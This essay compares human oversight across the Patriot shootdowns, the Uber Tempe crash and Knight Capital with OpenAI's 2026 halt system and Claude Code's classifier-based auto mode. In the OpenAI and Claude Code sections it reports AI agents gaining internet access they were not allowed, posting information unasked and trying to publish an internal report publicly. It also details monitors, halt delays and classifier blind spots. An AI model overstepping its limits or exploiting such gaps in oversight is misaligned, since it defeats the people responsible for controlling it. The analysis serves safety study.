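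On 2 April, in Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare for an engagement. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker for the final approach, and with no ballistic missile there, the seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk.

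Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. This is a mode error, which *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) describes as acting in a way that suits one mode of a machine while it is in another. The approval step worked as designed, because nothing fired until a person gave an order, but that person didn't realise the order would make the batteries fire.

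Central Command gave a different account. According to its summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also mistook the jet for a missile. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

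These accounts disagree about whether the track was a real aircraft or interference, and about whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley explains how operators could have seen a missile, and the Post noted that the official summary did not. But his is a personal account published more than a decade later, without recordings or radar data. An outsider can't settle the matter from these two documents.

According to the official account, agreement between batteries made the error worse. A second report adds confidence only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first's. Batteries with the same kind of radar and similar classification rules may well make the same mistake about the same aircraft.

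The tactical director may have had one more chance to stop the missile after launch. Hawley reports that an Army board wanted to reprimand the director for not aborting it, because the board thought there was enough evidence by then to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an F/A-18. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

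Radar crews still mistake aircraft for missiles. In December 2024, the crew of a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both people aboard the jet ejected safely.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

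The test car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own driving system, which steered, braked and accelerated along a fixed route. The operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road, keep hands and feet close to the controls, and take over in an emergency.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a four-lane stretch of road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data and the video from inside the cabin. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), makes it possible to compare what the car and its operator did.

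| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards the phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her about 350 feet ahead; classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, classifies her as an unknown object; predicts no movement | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle; predicts no movement | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle; predicts travel along the next lane | Looking down |
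| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle; predicts no movement | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle; predicts travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; recognises an emergency and suppresses braking | Looking down |
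| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Turns the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator turned the wheel. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software failed to predict her path correctly. It based its predictions partly on an object's previous positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It therefore repeatedly lost the evidence that she was walking steadily into the car's lane. It also treated unknown objects as stationary, because they had no expected destination. The design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, even though the operators' training covered them and operators encountered them routinely.

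When the software did recognise the emergency, it did not brake hard. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so it had programmed a one-second pause that it called "action suppression". During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. The system did not alert the operator when the pause began.

After the pause, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision within set limits. Deceleration could not exceed 7 metres per second squared or increase by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. By then it was too late to avoid the woman within those limits, so the system did not brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. It started to plan a gradual slowdown and sounded the alert.

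### Where the time went

The system had 5.6 seconds between first detecting the woman and hitting her. It used them as follows:

- 4.4 seconds passed before it recognised the emergency;
- 1.0 second went on suppressed braking;
- 0.2 seconds remained when it alerted the operator.

The one-second delay in braking is the most striking of these choices, but removing it might not have prevented the collision. At the permitted rate of increase, braking needed 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, and the system detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Earlier braking would have reduced the car's speed, but to avoid the woman within those limits, the software would have had to identify her path sooner.

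The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency brakes, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. In the simulations, the factory system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. It avoided the collision in 17 variations and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. These results come from the manufacturer and assume ideal sensors, but a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British safety organisation, also found that a standard car could avoid a dummy or slow down significantly.

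The operator's delay was a separate problem. The NTSB found that the operator's phone had streamed a television show throughout the trip. The operator spent about a third of the driving time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where the phone was, and once looked there for 26.5 seconds continuously. In the last three minutes, the operator looked down 23 times.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond. The shorter figure accounts for the curve the car was still leaving when its system first detected her, since drivers in a curve tend not to look outside their lane. The car reached the straight section 3.9 seconds before impact, and hard braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. The 1.9-second figure is cautious. At the braking rate the police measured, the car needed about 70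 feet to stop from 44 mph, which leaves closer to 2.7 seconds if the brakes take hold instantly.

The operator responded fairly quickly after looking up, starting to steer in about one second. Almost all the human delay came from not looking. Earlier in the same trip, the system sounded an alert that it was about to disengage, and the operator took control 3 seconds later. The alert before the crash left the operator only 0.2 seconds to respond.

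The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Uber had originally put two people in each car. In autumn 2017, after introducing a tablet that made note-taking easier, it switched to one person per car so that it could run more cars. Supervisors had video of the operators but rarely looked at it. Uber still caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in the eleven months to February 2018, so it had evidence that some operators weren't monitoring the car properly.

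I don't think the operator's share of the blame reduces Uber's, or the reverse. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death, and Uber had made safety depend almost entirely on the operator paying attention.

### How quickly people take over

Researchers have measured many such responses, mostly in driving simulators. A car drives itself, an alert sounds, and the driver has to take control. De Winter and colleagues note that Zhang and colleagues had gathered 129 of these experiments by 2019. The mean takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds, and the averages for individual conditions ranged from under 1 second to nearly 20.

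Drivers took longer to take over when they were holding a device such as a phone, had been doing something that occupied their eyes, or received only a visual request. They were faster when the situation was urgent or when they had already practised a takeover in the experiment. Conditions with slower averages also had more variation between drivers. A designer who allows only for the average response time will leave many people too little time, particularly in the conditions where people are slowest.

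These figures usually start from an alert, so they leave out the time a monitor needs to notice the problem unaided. They also usually stop when the driver first brakes, steers or takes hold of the wheel, which can happen before the driver understands the situation. Gold and colleagues found in 2013 that drivers with less warning acted sooner but made worse decisions. In a 2014 simulator study, Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after taking over. The Uber operator's turn of the wheel would count as a takeover, even though it did not save the woman in the road.

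People find it harder to notice things the longer they watch. The half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited goes back to Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who studied the problem during the Second World War because radar operators were missing targets. Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in regular steps for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour, although these were in plain view and took no skill to recognise.

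Reliable machines make this worse, because people are poorer at detecting failures when failures are rare, according to research cited by the NTSB. Hawley recalls that after the Patriot shootdowns, the Army general Michael Vane asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that it is unrealistic to expect people monitoring automation to stay vigilant for long periods.

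The Uber crash is not a pure example of declining vigilance, because the operator's longest look away came early in the trip, more than 23 minutes before the crash. Someone who chooses to watch television needs a different remedy from someone who tries to watch the road and fails. A camera can detect the first person fairly easily, but the second may be looking straight ahead. Inattention is not inevitable, either. De Winter and colleagues point to experiments in which automated driving improved people's awareness of the road, which can happen when they have a reason to stay attentive.

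### Would approval have helped?

A monitor catches a failure only if the response time is shorter than the harm window. In Tempe, the window was at most 5.6 seconds, and 3.9 seconds for a driver with ordinary habits of looking. An attentive operator could have responded in time, with little to spare. This operator looked down for about five seconds and took another second to respond, which was too late.

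The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to act, which was enough time to press a button. But the harm window starts at the first visible sign of a failure, and the crew's display showed no such sign before they fired. More time would have helped only if new evidence had arrived, such as a change in the flight path or a call from headquarters.

For the same reason, requiring that crew to approve the launch would probably not have saved the Tornado. According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew decided to fire, which is already close to approval, whereas Hawley blames the Army's reliance on automatic mode. Under either arrangement, the crew believed a missile was coming towards them.

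In the F/A-18 case, a prompt stating that the order would launch a missile might well have saved Nathan White if Hawley is right that the tactical director did not intend to fire. If Central Command's account is right, the command centre did intend to fire and would have accepted the prompt.

Approval by someone with different information is a different kind of check. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but it didn't launch at anything else either, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came. Hawley says the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission.

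Nobody could have approved each of the Uber car's actions, because it adjusted its steering and speed continuously. An approval step prevents harm by holding an action back, so it would not have addressed the danger in Tempe, where the car kept going when it should have braked. Action suppression already delayed emergency braking by a second to give the operator time to intervene, but the operator did not know the delay had started. Automatic braking that did not wait for a person would have given the woman a better chance.

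## Stopping many actions at once: Knight Capital in 2012 and OpenAI in 2026

The Uber operator had seconds to act, and the Patriot crew had about a minute. On 1 August 2012, staff at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had about 45 minutes, and the firm still lost more than $460 million. Its software was sending orders to the stock market far faster than anyone could review them. People could control the orders only in bulk, by setting limits beforehand or halting them all.

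The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, investigated, and most of what follows comes from its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

### Seven servers out of eight

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, received "parent" orders, such as a customer's order to buy shares, and sent them to the market as one or more smaller "child" orders. SMARS still contained an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares traded so far and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in SMARS without retesting Power Peg, which then had no working way to stop.

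In July 2012, Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code would replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight SMARS servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The flag now started the new code on seven servers but Power Peg on the eighth.

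Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 until then, an internal system responded to orders for pre-market trading by sending 97 emails to a group of staff. The emails named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't look at them when they came in. The wording may also have been a problem, since "Power Peg disabled" could sound like good news to someone who knew that Knight had retired the feature nine years earlier.

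When trading began, the eighth server sent child orders continuously for every parent order it received. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS. Senior staff saw a large position building up in the "33 Account", where Knight temporarily put trades that its systems couldn't match to an unfilled order. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly trace them.

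The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they undid the latest change, a sensible first move when software misbehaves, by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This spread the fault to those servers, because only the new code had kept the flag from starting Power Peg there.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

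### What each minute cost

If Knight's $460 million loss built up evenly over 45 minutes, the firm lost about $10.2 million a minute. A halt after t minutes would have saved $460 million × (1 − t/45).

| Halt after | Lost by then | Saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $450 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million |
| 20 minutes | $204 million | $256 million |

Knight probably did not lose money at an even rate. Trading must have sped up once the fault spread to more servers, so Knight may have lost less than $204 million by minute 20, in which case a halt then would have saved more than the table shows. Part of the loss also depended on the prices Knight got later, when it unwound the positions. The figures are therefore rough, but good enough to show the scale.

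Knight's accident also differs from the ones in Tempe and Kuwait, where stopping slightly too late would have prevented little or none of the harm. Knight's losses built up over 45 minutes, so even a halt at minute 20 could have prevented the last 25 minutes of trades and saved more than half the money.

The staff could see that something was badly wrong, and they could have disconnected the router. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without that guidance, they first tried to find the cause, which they needed to know to repair the router. But the router was building up positions nobody had ordered, and that was enough reason to disconnect it before they found the cause.

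Disconnecting also cuts off customers. SMARS alone carried about 1% or more of US share trading, and a broker that cut off its customers at every anomaly would soon lose them. That is a reason to set the conditions for a halt in advance, so that nobody has to weigh angry customers against an unexplained position while the firm loses $10 million a minute.

### A hundred shares at a time

Knight's 4 million trades totaled 397 million shares, an average of about 100 shares per trade, which is an ordinary size. Each child order also traced back to a real parent order. A person asked to approve a child order would have seen a small purchase for a real customer and had no reason to refuse.

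The fault was visible only in the total volume of trading. The 212 parent orders that set off Power Peg were small retail orders, but each led to almost 19,000 trades on average. This is a cross-step failure, like the emptied archive on the laptop, and a reviewer could have caught it only if the prompt had also shown how many shares Knight had already traded for that customer.

Per-action approval would still have prevented most of the loss, but only by slowing trading down. One person would need 463 days without a break to give 4 million approvals at 10 seconds each. At that rate, even a reviewer who accepted every order would have let through only 270 in the 45 minutes, which is too slow for Knight to have stayed in business.

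Knight had an automated check on individual orders, and it failed in a similar way. The check limited an order's price to within 9.5% of the best price in the market. It didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, including the 212 orders. Even if it had, it would have let bad orders through as long as the market price had moved by less than 9.5%.

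The totals, by contrast, were clearly abnormal. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%. Comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it would have exposed the fault, but Knight had no control that did this.

Knight did have a $2 million limit on the 33 Account. The unwanted positions eventually came to $6.65 billion, counting purchases and short sales together. If they built up evenly in that account, they passed the limit in 0.8 seconds. A program could have reacted that fast, though a person could not, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Staff relied instead on a screen that showed positions after the trades had happened. The screen gave no automatic alerts and didn't show the limits, so viewers had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures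 were wrong that morning.

### Limits that do not wait for a person

Knight was already under a legal duty to have automatic limits. The SEC had adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. The rule covers brokers with direct access to the exchanges, whose controls must be reasonably designed to block:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a total credit or capital limit set in advance;
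- erroneous orders, meaning those whose price or size is outside set bounds, either singly or over a short period, and those that look like duplicates.

These controls have to act before an order reaches the market. The capital limit, the short-period test and the search for duplicates also need a record of earlier orders, which a reviewer of single orders lacks. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but these ignored orders that had been sent but not yet filled, so a group could reach its limit with more trades already coming.

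Knight knew how to build a cut-off, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. It had also lost nearly $7.5 million in a smaller accident in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used data from a weekend test to quote prices on Monday morning. Knight fixed that desk's system but did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders. When it checked its compliance with the new rule, it mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million, slightly more than it lost in an average minute of the 2012 accident, to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

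A limit on totals catches only failures that make some total unusual. If the router had bought the wrong companies' shares in the right quantities, it would have crossed no capital limit. Tightening a limit to prevent more harm also makes it more likely to stop legitimate business on a busy day. On the laptop, a cap of 50 deletions an hour would stop a runaway clean-up, but only after the agent had deleted the signed contract, which was its third deletion.

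### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI faces a related problem when it trains and tests AI agents, which take too many steps for staff to approve each one. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, OpenAI describes how a model built for long tasks behaved during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access. It argues that checking individual actions is no longer enough when a model works for hours, days or weeks.

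This is the same difficulty Knight had, but harder to solve. Knight could have compared the number of shares ordered with the number traded. No such comparison shows the overall effect of an agent's run, so a person or a program has to read the steps and judge it.

On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November and summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The public learned of the pause several days after it began. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to 25 September or just after, later than OpenAI's own date.

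It was the second such halt that summer. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in some training after a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the safeguards OpenAI added after the July incident proved insufficient.

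A pause on this scale is a blunt use of command authority. Managers stopped all the riskiest runs until the company had fixed the gap and tested the fix, so they did not have to work out which run would go wrong next. OpenAI lost eleven days of work and decided to restart the training of the model involved from scratch.

Stopping the original run had gone less smoothly. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should have followed but didn't, and it took two and a half more hours for anyone to halt the run by hand, a delay also reported in Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026).

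So OpenAI knew about the problem within 18 minutes, and the rest of the delay came from stopping it. Perhaps the person who acknowledged the alert assumed that the shutdown had worked. An overseer who relies on an automatic shutdown still has to check that it worked.

### Thirty-five seconds to stop, up to an hour to decide

OpenAI now has a central halt system for its research, described in its *Control Room*, that stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains the steps. A monitor sends the system the identifier of the job to stop. The next time that job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time.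 OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests until the service returns. Engineers call this failing closed. In the September incident, by contrast, the run continued when the shutdown failed. Failing closed protects against a broken Control Room, but it can't help if no person or monitor sends the instruction to stop.

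Whether 35 seconds is fast depends on what the job is doing. In that time, an agent that acts every 2 seconds could take about 17 more actions. Knight's router would have made about 50,000 more trades and lost about $6 million, still far less than the $460 million Knight actually lost. Refusing further output also can't recall a message the model has already sent.

The decision to stop can take much longer. In August, OpenAI said that it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. If both periods run in full, the decision takes an hour and the halt adds 35 seconds, about 1% of the total.

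The instruction to pause when in doubt is probably the more valuable part of OpenAI's rule. Knight's router kept running while staff tried to find out what was wrong. Under OpenAI's rule, a team that still doesn't understand the problem after half an hour has to stop the run. This will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but a paused training run can usually resume, whereas Knight could not take back its trades.

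For some failures, OpenAI has removed the human decision. EconoTimes reports that if a research model reaches the internet, the system now automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. Like a capital limit, this relies on a condition that a program can test. Deception or a misread goal is harder to test for. OpenAI uses automated investigators to examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. It estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

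The 30-minute target also starts only once the monitoring system flags something. In late September, OpenAI was still reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one of them, according to Condon, agents found public information from the SEC and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. A few posts of public information would not trip a volume limit, and a 35-second halt can't help until someone knows about the posts. A technical block on posting could have prevented this without anyone noticing it first.

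## Permission prompts and their automated replacement in Claude Code

OpenAI's halt system stops a run that has already gone wrong. Coding agents usually have an earlier safeguard, a prompt that holds a command until someone accepts it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits files on a programmer's computer and runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that, by default, the agent used to ask before every file edit and shell command, so nobody could leave a large task running unattended.

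On 14 August 2026, Anthropic dropped most of those prompts for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In the replacement, called auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, judges the agent's riskier actions instead of the person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the company's reasons and test results. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. According to its *Permission modes*, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan unless the user or their organisation has chosen otherwise.

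### What people did with the prompts

In the old arrangement, now called Manual mode, a prompt shows the proposed command. The user can allow it once, refuse it, or allow it and stop similar prompts from appearing. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March 2026 in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company thinks many people approve by reflex, which is known as approval fatigue.

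Other researchers have found signs of the same habit. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) studied 16 people who use AI agents. Only three said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the effort they put into comments fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

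Many Claude Code users also turned off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered every command that starts with "python". A Python script can delete a folder or send it to a stranger, so such a rule allows almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

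*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A few reports involved both problems. The realistic alternative to auto mode was therefore a mix of hurried approvals and no prompts at all, which is a much lower standard than careful review.

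### Three per cent of commands, 39 per cent of plans

Claude Code can also research a task and write a plan before it edits anything. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission requests. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people review plans more carefully.

That may be true, but a rejection rate depends on how many requests are bad as well as on how many bad ones people notice. Suppose 1,000 permission requests include two dangerous commands, and users reject 30 requests. The rejection rate is 3% whether they caught both dangerous commands, one or neither. A perfect reviewer would reject only the two dangerous commands, a rate of 0.2%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for its own coding agent approves about 99% of the requests it receives. That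 is a higher approval rate than Claude Code's users have, and fatigue can't explain it because the reviewer is a program.

People also reject plans and commands for reasons other than danger. Someone who turns down a plan chooses "No, keep planning" and tells Claude what to change, so probably many of the 39% are requests for a revision. Someone may refuse a safe command because they prefer another tool.

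Plans do make it easier to notice that the agent has misread its goal. A programmer who asked for a faster search page can tell from the plan that the agent intends to redesign it, but a request to edit a single file would look normal whether the agent was speeding up the page or redesigning it. A plan also arrives before any work has started and is usually written in ordinary language. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that plans and before-and-after comparisons of files give reviewers the most information, while most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line.

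However, reading a plan can't reveal commands the agent hasn't thought of yet. In Claude Code, the usual first choice for approving a plan is to continue in auto mode, which leaves the classifier, rather than the person who read the plan, to check the individual steps.

### How auto mode decides

Each action goes through a fixed series of checks, and the first one that applies decides the outcome. The user's rules come first and can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode ignores the broadest permissions, such as the Python rule, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

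Next, Claude Code allows most read-only actions and edits to files inside the project folder, except for some protected files. Programmers normally keep a history of their project, so they can review and undo these edits later. The classifier checks the remaining actions, mainly shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

In the design Anthropic described in March, the classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model processes the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and the second answer is final.

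Anthropic tested the two-stage classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages, because they might contain a prompt injection. A separate program scans that content and warns the agent if something looks like an attack. Since March, Anthropic has added the project's standing instructions to what the classifier receives. Before a command that could discard unsaved work,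 the classifier also receives a report on whether there is any.

Access to the agent's earlier actions could help the classifier catch failures that span several steps. In the laptop example, it might have a record of the backups going into the archive, although each check covers only part of the session. Its list of actions to block also includes destroying files that existed before the session, mass deletion in cloud storage, and changes to live systems.

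When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. With a false-block rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach twenty blocks, which means many users will rarely see a pause. When the agent runs as a background job with nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent continues. The March version ended the job instead.

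### Four reasons an agent does something dangerous

Anthropic designed auto mode around four causes of dangerous actions:

- An overeager agent understands what the user wants but goes further than the user would allow.
- An agent makes an honest mistake about what its action will affect, for example by treating a shared system as a private test copy.
- A prompt injection redirects the agent.
- A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. In March, Anthropic said it did not currently see this in practice.

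The classifier has to detect that an action goes beyond the user's request, but it doesn't have to identify which cause applies, because the remedy is always to block the action. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Nothing in the user's request had suggested making the report public, and the classifier blocked the attempt.

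Overeager actions are harder to judge when the user's words seem to authorise them. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked.

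Honest mistakes are hard to catch for a different reason. Suppose a user says "cancel my job", and the agent looks up the jobs running on a shared computer and picks the one with the most similar name. The classifier doesn't receive the search results, so it can't check whose job the agent picked. Anthropic's solution is to block the action unless the user has named the job.

Auto mode does little to catch silent defects. If the agent puts the wrong tax rate into a file inside the project, the classifier doesn't check the edit, and somebody has to find the error when reviewing the finished work.

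### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

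| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Together they would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%: 137 that both blocked, 800 that only the classifier blocked, and 6 that only the testers blocked. Adding a human reviewer to the classifier would therefore have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

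Part of the reason is that the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. If their errors had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they caught only six. That is a small number, but it suggests a shared weakness like that of the two Patriot batteries.

People also did worse as the sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the clearest sign of approval fatigue in the study, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through them faster from the start.

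Even early in a session, however, the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't explain most of the misses, and shorter sessions or fewer prompts would not have prevented them.

### Would people do better on their own projects?

The testers were working in an environment set up for the study, so they had no customers to lose or code of their own to protect, and they may not have known what a normal command looked like there. A programmer who sees a command to delete their own company's database has more reason to stop. Knowing they were being evaluated might have made the testers more careful, but probably not enough to make up for having nothing at stake.

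People did much better in another experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these oversteps.

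Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants had little chance to get used to harmless prompts. Results varied widely between actions. Of the 34 people who were asked to approve every action, 27 refused to let the agent post publicly that they were travelling, but only four refused an unrequested call to the airport. Some approvals of the call may not have been mistakes, since a traveller might welcome it.

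For a second group, an AI model screened the actions and passed ten of the 18 to the person, including all seven that went too far. Although these participants had fewer prompts to answer, they blocked 53.9% of the seven, no better than the people who saw all 18 actions.

The human catch rate therefore depends heavily on the task and the prompt, so 13.6% should not be treated as a general figure. Anthropic also paid for the study, published the results and sells the product that performed better. It reports that business users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which gives it a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. Even so, a modest bias cannot explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

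### Flagged sessions and 52 real cases

Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026, when auto mode was still optional. It had an AI model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

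These percentages cover only the sessions that the safety systems flagged. Multiplying each percentage by the share of that kind of session that was flagged gives the share of all such sessions that were both flagged and seriously harmful. That share would be higher for auto mode if the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times (6.3/2.4) as often as the other sessions. Anthropic did not report how often each kind was flagged.

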